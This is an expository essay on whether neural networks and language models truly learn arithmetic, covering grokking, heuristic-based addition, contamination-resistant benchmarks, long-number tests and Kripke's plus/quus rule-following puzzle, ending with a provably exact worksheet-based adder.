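A network can change its method during training, which is one reason to look inside it. Power and colleagues described such a case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of operations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In addition modulo 97, for example, 96 + 1 = 0. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits to show its size.

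On one such table, for division, the network trained on half the entries and fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It still did badly on the other half, and took nearly a million steps to master it. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Someone who tested the network early would have seen only memorisation, even though it later interpolated the missing entries almost perfectly.

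*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) explains what a similar network learned, a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. After grokking, the network added numbers by rotation around a circle.

The network represents each number *a* as a point on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their sines and cosines using standard identities such as

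cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

This gives the position of *a* + *b* on the circle. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* equals *a* + *b* after wrapping around.

With one circle and *k* = 1, an answer wrong by 1 would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer wrong by 1 would score about −2.

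To test this explanation, the researchers removed parts of the network's calculation. Removing the five frequencies destroyed its performance, while removing the others did no harm. They also found that the sudden jump in scores on new sums came from a gradual change inside the network, where the circular method had been developing well before the jump. The network first memorised answers, then built the general method alongside them, and finally discarded the memorised answers.

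### Heuristics in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) studied how four of these models (two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) arrive at their answers. They replaced values a model had computed internally for one problem with values from another, and observed which replacements changed the answer. This let them trace the calculation to about 1.5% of the neurons in each relevant layer.

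Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One might become active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of all the answers in that range. Others responded to the range of one of the inputs or to a remainder, such as whether a result is even. Many neurons together raised the score of the correct answer, though none calculated it alone. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor simple memorisation. In copies of Pythia saved throughout training, the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early on.

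In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the order in which models learn the digits of a product. The models learned the first and last digits quickly and the middle ones much later. The researchers attribute this to how many input digits are needed to predict each output digit. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, so a table of 100 cases is enough to get it right every time. The leading digits of the two numbers usually give a good guess at the first digit of the product. The middle digits depend on more of the input digits and on the carries.

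Deng and colleagues conclude that the models first learn shortcuts that use few symbols and then add more complicated ones, without learning the multiplication algorithm. These shortcuts differ from reasoning shortcuts because a model can use them while recognising every digit correctly. The order in which the models learn is weaker evidence of how they multiply than an internal analysis would be, because a pupil learning long multiplication would probably also master the last digit first, as it needs no carrying.

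Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied cyclic concepts such as the months of the year, and found that a language model reuses ordinary base-10 addition to work with them. To find the month six months after August, such a model would add 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. A model could instead move six places around a circle of twelve, much as Nanda's network moves around its circles.

A component that a model uses for sums and also for calculations with months is less closely tied to how sums are written. This complicates the view that models do arithmetic with a set of tricks for particular problems. But reuse doesn't show that the component follows a general algorithm, since a model could also reuse a bag of heuristics.

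### Can heuristics or an unfamiliar method count as addition?

Vague heuristics can combine to give an exact answer. If one favours answers from 150 to 159 and another favours answers ending in 8, only 158 fits both. With 100 such ranges and ten final digits, a model could pick out any whole number from 0 to 999. If the right heuristics always became active, the model would add perfectly for sums up to 999.

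The school method also relies on a collection of small facts, the 200 cases of the local rule, but these apply in every column. A heuristic for answers between 150 and 180 works only in that range, so a model would need new heuristics for larger numbers. The objection to a bag of heuristics is therefore strongest when someone claims that the model can extrapolate. Within a fixed range, a complete set of heuristics gives the same answers as the rule, as would a lookup table. An incomplete set should be detectable, because its errors would cluster where few heuristics apply.

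Nanda's network, by contrast, uses a method that looks nothing like school arithmetic but rests on an exact identity. The identity holds for every pair of numbers, including the 70% of sums left out of the network's training data. People also add in different ways, such as moving beads on an abacus or sliding marked rulers past each other. These all count as addition, so it would be odd to reject a correct method only because it uses cosines.

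A better objection is that the network's concept is narrow. Its 113 symbols form a closed circle, so it cannot represent a 114th number. Its task also never required it to represent 5 as larger than 3, or as the result of adding 1 to 3 twice. It has learned addition modulo 113, which is a real mathematical operation but only part of what people usually mean by addition.

The four-sum example suggests a way to judge both cases. The wrong readings of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 worked until the learner had to add 0 and 2. A tester who suspects that a method is too narrow can likewise look for a problem that uses the same concept in a new way, such as comparing two numbers or adding a third.

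## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

Li and colleagues knew which HINT expressions were new to their networks. Outsiders can't know which expressions are new to a commercial language model, because it was trained on much of the web and its developer seldom publishes a full list of the training data.

GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school word problems, has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, but both sets are on the web with their answers. A model whose training data are unknown may therefore have been trained on the test problems, which researchers call *contamination*. If so, the model can answer them from memory, and its score doesn't even measure interpolation.

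Testers therefore change a problem but keep its rule. They put in new numbers, swap the order of a sum or replace the digits with other symbols, and then work out the new answer. A model that applies the rule should do as well as before, while one that memorized the old answer should do worse. This reasoning fails if the change also makes the problem harder, which is the main weakness of several experiments below.

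### New numbers in old word problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 language models on them.

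For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range of scores on the new versions, often more than one standard deviation above the average. Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores further. Contamination would explain both results. The average drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o, and larger for others, such as Google's Gemma2-9B.

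Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied between versions of the test. The gap between the best and worst scores was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone produces gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points apart.

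The results from the 21 models are better evidence, but they aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, that would have raised every model's score on them. The researchers kept the new numbers close to the original ranges and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

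Another of their tests avoids the problem of harder numbers by adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In an invented example, a question about how many eggs a farmer sold might also mention that six of the eggs were brown. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. The calculation was no harder, so these models must have used the wrong numbers. However, school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, and a pupil who has learned to use every number in the question might make the same mistake.

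Writing templates by hand is slow, so Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, had a language model do most of the work. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The language model writes this as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that it gives the published answer, 72. The language model then generates new values and lists the words to replace. The program makes the replacements, so that Natalia sells to 30 friends in April and "a fifth as many" in May, and recalculates the answer as 30 + 30/5 = 36.

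They changed only problems that OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b had solved. Of the 1,885 GSM8K problems the model solved, 732 remained after automatic checks. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Model | 2,000 original problems | 732 changed problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3 | 87.8 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4 | 74.2 | 25.8 |

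Barker and colleagues measure every drop from 100% because gpt-oss-120b had solved the original versions of all 732 problems, but the other two models had not. Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that gpt-oss-120b solved, and DeepSeek-R1 solved at most 88%. If the 732 problems were typical of the 1,885, the actual drops were at most about 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

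The same calculation gives odd results on MAWPS, a collection of shorter word problems. DeepSeek-R1 got 88.4% of the originals right and 96.6% of the changed versions, yet the calculation counts this as a drop of 3.4 points. The new numbers are unlikely to have made the problems easier, but the selection had removed problems that were hard for gpt-oss-120b.

The 12-point drop for gpt-oss-120b itself is the most useful figure, but it may be too high. The model may have solved some original questions by luck, so it might have scored below 100% on a second attempt. Some changed questions may also be faulty, since the researchers relied mainly on automatic checks. Running all three models again on the 732 originals would give each a proper baseline.

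### Choosing the calculation and doing it

A model can fail a changed word problem because it picks the wrong operations or because it miscalculates. Liu and Ran (2026) created the GSM-AB dataset to separate these causes in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*. Its 2,000 word problems have numbers of three to six digits and two to six operations, with 100 problems for each combination. Liu and Ran wrote the six-digit expressions first, then replaced the numbers with shorter ones, leaving the operations and brackets unchanged.

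Each model answered every problem twice, once by reasoning in words and once by writing a short program in the language Lean. A computer ran the program and did the arithmetic, so the model only had to set up the calculation. Both models in the table received one worked example and had their internal "thinking" mode turned off. Each cell gives the percentage correct in words, then with a program.

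| Model | 3 digits, 2 operations | 3 digits, 6 operations | 6 digits, 2 operations | 6 digits, 6 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 95 / 100 | 76 / 94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 / 100 | 87 / 95 | 73 / 100 | 21 / 92 |

On the hardest problems, Qwen3.5-27B set up the calculation correctly at least 92% of the time but reached the right answer in words only 21% of the time. Most of its failures were therefore in the arithmetic. A tester who saw only the scores in words might have concluded that the model didn't understand the problems.

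Smaller models also had trouble setting up the calculation. After training on about 1,400 examples, a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote correct programs for 86.5% of problems with two operations and 44.0% of those with four. Nearly all its programs ran in both cases, so the incorrect ones were mostly valid programs for the wrong calculation.

A language model rewrote the word problem's story for each set of numbers, and the stories for longer expressions were more complicated. The comparison between two and six operations therefore also reflects some extra difficulty in reading.

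### Reusing a formula

Barman and colleagues asked models to write down a problem's formula and then use it again. They took 214 GSM8K problems and wrote a partner for each, with a different story and numbers but the same formula. In one original problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each.

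Each model did three things:

1. It solved the laboratory problem directly. The answer is $3,485.
2. It read the egg problem, with the letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* assigned to the four quantities, and wrote a formula. A correct one is (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*.
3. It received its own formula, right or wrong, with the laboratory's numbers for the letters, and calculated the answer.

Two Qwen models were almost equally good at solving the problems directly, but not at reusing their formulas.

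| Model | Solved directly | Answered with its own formula | Same, with 13-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

Transfer scores differed by about 15 points, although direct scores were only 1.4 points apart. Barman and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can answer such problems without reliably grasping the general function behind them.

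Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and calculated correctly from 181 of those formulas. It got 186 answers right in total, so five were for problems where its formula was wrong. In those cases, either the wrong formula happened to give the right number or the model didn't follow it. Of its 28 wrong answers, 18 came from a wrong formula and 10 from a mistake in using a correct one.

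The last column mostly measures arithmetic. The largest quantity in each of these problems had 13 digits, and Qwen3-32B got the right answer from only 90 of its 191 correct formulas. It answered without thinking mode, in at most 1,024 tokens. When it received the 13-digit values matched to their letters but no formula, it scored 45.3%, about the same as with a formula. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although more than 85% of its formulas were correct.

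The researchers also helped the models by choosing the letters and saying what each one stood for. A person who understands the egg problem has to decide which quantities matter before writing a formula. Since the original problems are on the web, a model's training data may also include worked solutions to them.

In a simpler test, the models attempted 190 one-step addition and subtraction problems, first with numbers and then with letters. Qwen3-8B scored 90.0% with numbers and 64.7% with letters. But answers with letters had to match one exact form of the formula, so an equivalent formula could be marked wrong. Given five worked examples, some of the smallest models did better with letters than with numbers, so the gap doesn't always appear.

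In a further experiment, Barman and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B applied rules much more accurately when it wrote out the steps. The rules combined up to five operations, such as doubling and squaring. The model got 99.6% of the individual calculations right on their own. For whole rules, it got 27.5% right when it had to give only the final result and 97.2% when it wrote down each intermediate result.

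### New order and new symbols

Word problems make it hard to separate reading from calculation, so Yan, Lu and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, 2025) tested models on plain sums of two whole numbers of up to about 20 digits. They reasoned that a model that has the rule for addition should give the same answer to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*, do equally well when any ten symbols stand for the digits, and never do better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. In the published summary, 12 leading models scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on ordinary sums, but Yan and colleagues concluded that the models had failed all three tests and were matching patterns.

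According to the summary, models broke the rule of order in up to 20% of cases. But on the looser of two criteria, three small models (two from Meta's Llama family and one Qwen) broke it for an average of about 22% of 50,000 pairs, and the worst broke it for 27%.

Random errors can produce a figure like that. A model that gets 83% of sums right, with independent errors, will get exactly one of *A* + *B* and *B* + *A* right in 28% of pairs. The stricter criterion counts only pairs in which the difference between the two orders appeared in all ten attempts, and random errors should produce almost no such pairs. With some randomness in the models' choice of words, Llama-3.3-70B still had 1,771 of them, or 3.5%, while Qwen2.5-72B had only 25.

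The order of the numbers consistently affected some models. Both orders involve the same pairs of digits and the same carries, and these models could add the numbers in one order. Their methods must therefore depend partly on how the sum is laid out, which is a narrower fault than not knowing how to add.

Yan and colleagues describe accuracy that falls at four to six digits and recovers at eight to ten, which they attribute to models using different tricks for different lengths. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show this pattern. Its accuracy falls from 99.5% at one digit to 79% at nine, stays level until 13, then falls to 51.5% at 19 before rising to 57.7% at 20. Uneven results could also come from how some models split numbers. Llama 3, for example, processes up to three digits as a single unit, so adding one digit can change how the whole number is split.

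Replacing the digits 0 to 9 with the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c had the largest effect. In this notation, 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The table gives the percentage of sums answered correctly.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 0.6 |

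The summary gives the accuracy with letters as 7.5% or less, but several models score higher in the paper's tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56% suggests that longer written reasoning helps a great deal.

The letters may add a translation task, since a model might know how to add and still lose track of which digit each letter stands for. The prompt partly addressed this problem, because it contained the complete addition table for the letters, instructions to work column by column, and two worked examples. A model could follow these without translating the letters into digits. But it would still have to pick out single letters from a string such as "dcce", which it may receive in larger chunks, and look up as many as 20 columns in a table of 55 entries.

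A control task could help show whether a model fails at sums written in letters because it mistranslates the letters. The tester would ask the same model to rewrite strings of letters as digits and digits as letters, without doing any addition. Suppose it translates all three numbers in a sum correctly 90% of the time and adds ordinary digits correctly 99% of the time. It could then get about 89% of the sums in letters right by translating, adding and translating back. If it scored 8%, translation errors wouldn't explain the low score. If it could barely translate, the test with letters would be a poor measure of its ability to add. Spaces between the letters would also help the model receive them one at a time.

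Two further results on Qwen2.5-7B bear on the objection. In one, digits stood for other digits, so that 0 meant 1, for instance. Accuracy on numbers of one to three digits was 1.3%, compared with 55.4% when letters were used instead. Qwen models receive digits one at a time, so chunking can't be the cause. The usual meanings of the digits probably interfered, as they would for many people.

The other result is how accuracy with letters fell as numbers got longer. We calculated the predictions in the table for this report, assuming a constant 74.5% chance of getting each column right and using the middle length of each group.

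| Digits | Accuracy with letters | Predicted from slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 22.9% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fit is very close, as one would expect from a model that follows the column method but gets a quarter of the columns wrong, rather than from one with no method. The result is fragile, though. When the researchers also asked for the running total at every step, accuracy was 29.3% on the shortest numbers and 0.07% on numbers of four to six digits. The model's overall accuracy of 0.6% in the main test is also too low to match this table, so the conditions probably differed.

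### Changing the rule itself

In all these tests, ordinary arithmetic still gave the right answer. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used a card game in which the values of some cards change. The player gets four cards and has to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

Under the training rule, a king and a jack each count as 10, so a player with a king, a jack and two 2s can make 24 with 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13 and the jack as 11, so adding all four cards gives 28, and the player needs a different expression, such as 13 + 11 + 2 − 2. The prompt always states the current rule, so the player has the information needed to adapt.

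The researchers could also change the cards' colour but not their values, by training on black suits and testing on red ones. Colour affects only perception and the value of a king is part of semantics, so the game separates two of the levels that HINT varies.

They trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate correct solutions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model proposes a solution, a program checks it, and the model can try again. Both methods started from the same model, which already had some supervised training. The table gives success rates under the new card values.

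| Cards shown as | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

Chu and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed the colours, and concluded that RL teaches rules that generalise while SFT tends to memorise. The gains from RL in arithmetic were modest, and the model still failed about 85% of the time under the new values. Their most dramatic result was in a navigation task, where SFT on compass directions cut accuracy with "left" and "right" from 80.8% to 1.3%.

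The training data may also have made SFT look worse than it is. Every solution that the model imitated counted a king as 10, so the model could learn to produce such solutions without using the rule in the prompt. If it had been trained on several card values, with the prompt stating which applied, it would have needed to use the rule.

Later results from Yan and colleagues complicate the contrast. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in ordinary digits, using either SFT or a method that learns from stored pairs of right and wrong answers, which they class as RL. On sums written in letters, the model scored 0.58% before this training, 0.00% after SFT and 0.37% after the other method, so neither kind of training carried over to letters.

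Training on letters produced a much clearer difference. SFT raised accuracy with letters to 30.7%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 83.0% to zero. The other method reached 24.1% with letters and still scored 50.7% with digits. In the card game, SFT also lowered the model's score under the new values. Both experiments are stronger evidence that SFT on a narrow task can erase older abilities than that RL teaches general rules. RL can also hurt performance, as it did on one set of matrix problems in OMEGA.

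### Long arithmetic in late 2026

Testers can also avoid contamination by using long random numbers. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a multiplication problem that a tester makes from a random pair is almost certainly not in a model's training data.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 220 such problems at the end of October 2026. The sums used numbers of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 digits, and the products used numbers of 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems of each length. The leading models used a high reasoning setting and could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The table shows how many answers were exactly correct.

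| Model | Sums up to 100 digits (of 60) | 300-digit sums (of 20) | 1,000-digit sums (of 20) | Products (of 120) | Total (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 |

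The three leading models made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Mohsenvand's own system solved all 220 problems. It is a small model that reads three cells of a worksheet at a time, and the paper proves a guarantee of exactness for it.

Claude's results fit a constant error rate per column. Its four errors over 28,800 columns suggest a rate of about one in 7,200, which predicts 96% accuracy at 300 digits and 87% at 1,000, close to its actual scores of 95% and 85%. But some errors affected many columns. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits, and a model that drops one digit while copying could shift hundreds of others. Nine of Gemini's 13 failures occurred because it ran out of tokens.

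With only 20 problems per length, a model that gets them all right could still have a true accuracy of about 86%. Even so, these scores supersede many earlier reports of failure on long arithmetic. Balter and colleagues' fitted curve put GPT-5.4's chance of correctly multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros below 1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro began to make mistakes when multiplying ten-digit numbers. All three leading models now get 20-digit products and 100-digit sums right, whereas Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned off, got at most 39% of 35-digit sums right.

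Language models' progress in arithmetic depends on the model and on whether it writes out its working. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small models to calculate nearly 17,000 products of numbers with up to four digits. They allowed only ten tokens for each answer, leaving little room for working. The best model got 60.8% right. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% right on products of two three-digit numbers.

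Its wrong answers were on average only 1.1% away from the correct product. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, against about 44% expected by chance. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

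Mohsenvand's comparison used ordinary digits and stated each problem plainly, so it doesn't retest models on letters, irrelevant clauses or new card values. It also doesn't test whether a model can learn arithmetic from limited data. HINT's networks had to infer each rule from about a million problems with values no greater than 100. GPT-6.1 Sol and its rivals were almost certainly trained on explanations of column addition and long multiplication, along with many worked examples. Their scores show that they can apply these methods to new numbers, but not that they could have worked out the methods from a set of short sums and their answers.

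## What a score can establish about understanding

Leading language models now multiply random 20-digit numbers correctly, and some small networks add numbers hundreds of times longer than any in their training data. To get from such a score to the claim that a machine understands arithmetic, someone has to accept four premises:

1. The model solved problems outside its training range.
2. Only the general rule explains how it could do so.
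3. A learner that has the rule has the concept.
4. Having the concept is understanding.

### Leaving the training range

The first premise is easy to check for a network trained from scratch. No value in HINT's training data exceeds 100, so a problem involving 162 lies outside the range. With a commercial model, long random numbers ensure only that a problem is new. The training data may well include other problems of the same length, in which case solving a new one is interpolation.

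Barman and colleagues also question how far a model's success extends beyond its training data. They cite experiments in which small transformers coped with test problems slightly outside the training range but did much worse further out. A high score on a benchmark close to the training data may therefore show only that the model tolerates small changes. A tester can use problems further from the training data and report how far the model got, but no such test can cover every length to which a general rule applies.

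### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke built a puzzle on this gap in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Now you work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

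All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. It doesn't help to recall what you told yourself when you learned to add, because you gave yourself "only a finite number of examples", as Kripke points out in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic challenges you to name a fact about yourself that makes it true that you meant plus. This problem is stranger than predicting new cases from a limited sample, because the sceptic would raise it even if you knew everything about your past.

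A tester mostly has the ordinary problem of predicting untested answers from tested ones. They can ask a network for 68 + 57, and the answer 125 rules out quus, but not a function that differs from plus for larger numbers. Kripke's second function, which the encyclopedia calls skaddition, matches plus for all numbers small enough that a person could be disposed to add them in a lifetime, and gives 5 for larger ones. Similarly, a network that gets every 200-digit sum right could be computing a function that goes wrong at 201 digits.

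Kripke admits that the quus hypothesis is "absolutely wild" as a claim about a person, but something like it is often true of networks. Several language models added accurately within their training range, but their accuracy collapsed just past it. Barman and colleagues argue that Kripke's puzzle should lead us to expect such collapses from a model that has learned only the regularities of its training range. They conclude that no finite set of test results, even out-of-distribution ones, establishes by itself that a model has learned the rule.

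### Replies to the sceptic

The most discussed reply appeals to dispositions. Someone who means plus would answer 125 if asked, even if nobody ever asks, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections. People die before they could take in the largest numbers, so their dispositions are finite too. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fix meaning, that answer is correct for the function they mean. Finally, dispositions concern what a person will answer, not what they ought to answer given that they mean plus.

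Simon Blackburn and Neil Tennant try to meet the first objection by breaking addition into simple steps, such as adding single columns. Nobody can add two numbers with a trillion digits, but a competent adder can handle any stretch of the sum they are shown. If the stretch is 67 above 15, they work out that 7 + 5 gives 2 and carries 1, and that 6 + 1 + 1 gives 8. In *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, Podlaskowski (2012) objects that adding also means taking the columns in the right order, and nobody can keep that up for a trillion columns. He calls this the combination problem. His solution is to leave the adder's limits out of the description. He does not imagine an adder with unlimited memory, because people could imagine such an adder in many ways and would have to assume that it means plus to pick the right one.

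*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports a 1984 lecture in which Kripke argued that a machine's physical behavior alone doesn't determine which program it is running. Every physical machine sometimes jams and eventually breaks. We call this a malfunction because we assume that the machine is running, say, a multiplication program, but relative to some other program the same event could be a correct step. With a calculator, the designers' intentions settle which program it is supposed to run. Nobody designed the brain, so Kripke thinks the puzzle remains for people. A trained network falls between these two cases. Its developers chose addition as the target, so they can count an incorrect sum as an error, but they didn't write the procedure that the network uses.

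A second reply is that plus is simpler than quus. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that quadding, the act of applying quus, is "worse by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Critics object that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for simplicity. That objection matters little to a tester, who does compare hypotheses, but what is simple for the learner may differ from what is simple for the tester. For two-digit sums, reading the hundreds digit as a flag for a carry is a simpler rule than adding a column of hundreds, and Shintani's networks favoured the carry rule.

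Designers can build in a preference for the right rule, but Barman and colleagues argue that this shows only that people can program a procedure into a model, not that the model can learn new rules. They interpret the gains from Abacus-style positional embeddings this way because the embeddings largely determine how the network generalizes from its examples.

A third reply comes from the theory of *learning in the limit*, which studies learners that see ever more examples and may revise their guesses. A learner can start by accepting the claim that every number in an endless list is positive, then reject it at the first counterexample. This learner ends up with the right view after at most one change of mind. Someone unsure between plus and quus could likewise start with plus and wait for a counterexample. But however long the learner goes without seeing one, it can never be certain that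 none will appear.

Barman and colleagues object that the method assumes the words keep the same meaning as the list grows, which Kripke's sceptic disputes. They also cite a proof that certain models can't learn such claims in the limit with one change of mind. The proof covers models that assign about equal probability to all unfamiliar cases. Real networks often assign very unequal probabilities to them, and it is an open question whether those probabilities favour the right rule.

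Kripke, writing on Wittgenstein's behalf, gives up looking for a fact inside the speaker. We may say that Jones means plus if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes look like ordinary slips, unlike answering 5 for 68 + 57. Other people's corrections then provide the standard that a solitary speaker lacks. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour and traces the norms of language to its social function. Blackburn objects that a community also gives only finitely many answers, which fit skaddition as well as addition.

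Barman and colleagues accept the community's role but see a difference between people and models. Other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test is graded against a fixed list of answers. The difference is real, though smaller for a model in daily use, because its developers may retrain it on users' complaints. Shared practice also determines only which answers count as correct, and doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce them.

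### The same argument applied to people

Kripke's quus argument was about people. A child sees only a finite number of sums, as did the child's teacher. If the argument alone showed that a model has no rule for addition, it would also show that no person has one.

Researchers therefore have to find out by observation what separates most people from the models in the experiments. One difference is that the models' performance collapses suddenly on longer numbers. This is good evidence about those models, and it does not depend on Kripke's book.

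Barman and colleagues also propose that learners get beyond finite examples through *abstraction*, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and *recursion*, which applies a step to its own result. The sceptic has an answer to this too. Kripke considers someone who explains plus as putting *x* marbles in one heap and *y* in another, combining the heaps and counting all the marbles. The sceptic replies that by "count" this person may have meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. Any test of recursion similarly covers only finitely many repetitions. Barman and colleagues call their justification for the two principles pragmatic, which is fair, because the principles help a tester design better experiments but don't refute the sceptic.

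### A finite check for every length

A tester can prove, though, that a machine will correctly add numbers of any length, under one condition. Mohsenvand shows this with Sketchpad, the small system that solved all 220 problems in his comparison of language models. It consists of a network with 0.8 billion parameters, a sheet of cells, and an ordinary program called the runtime. At each step the runtime gives the network three cells of the sheet and the name of an operation. The network outputs a result, the runtime writes it on the sheet, and the network keeps no record of the step.

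For addition, the three cells are the incoming carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. This is how the system works out 653 + 49:

| Step | Carry | Top | Bottom | Network's output | Written on the sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 3 | 9 | 12 | 2, carry 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0, carry 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | blank | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | blank | blank | blank | halt | nothing |

The carry cell is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or holds one of ten digits. That makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views, which are the 200 cases of the local rule and 42 more in which at least one of those other two cells is blank.

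Suppose the network gives the right output for all 242 views. The first step of any sum presents one of these views, so the first output is right. The sheet then looks as it would in a perfect calculation, so the second view is also one of the 242, and the second output is right too. The same reasoning applies to every later step, however many columns the sum has. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446 views. The network gave the right output for all of them, in a check that took three and a half minutes on a laptop.

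Checking the views directly is also more thorough than testing long sums. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 views, so a network could get all nine right and still be wrong about some of the other 40.

The certificate covers a particular copy of the network running on a particular device, because rounding can change the network's outputs. Mohsenvand therefore measured the gap between the correct output's score and the next highest score. The smallest gap was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry, so changing each score by less than 1.51 cannot alter any answer. In an earlier version of the system, compressing the numbers in the network turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9.

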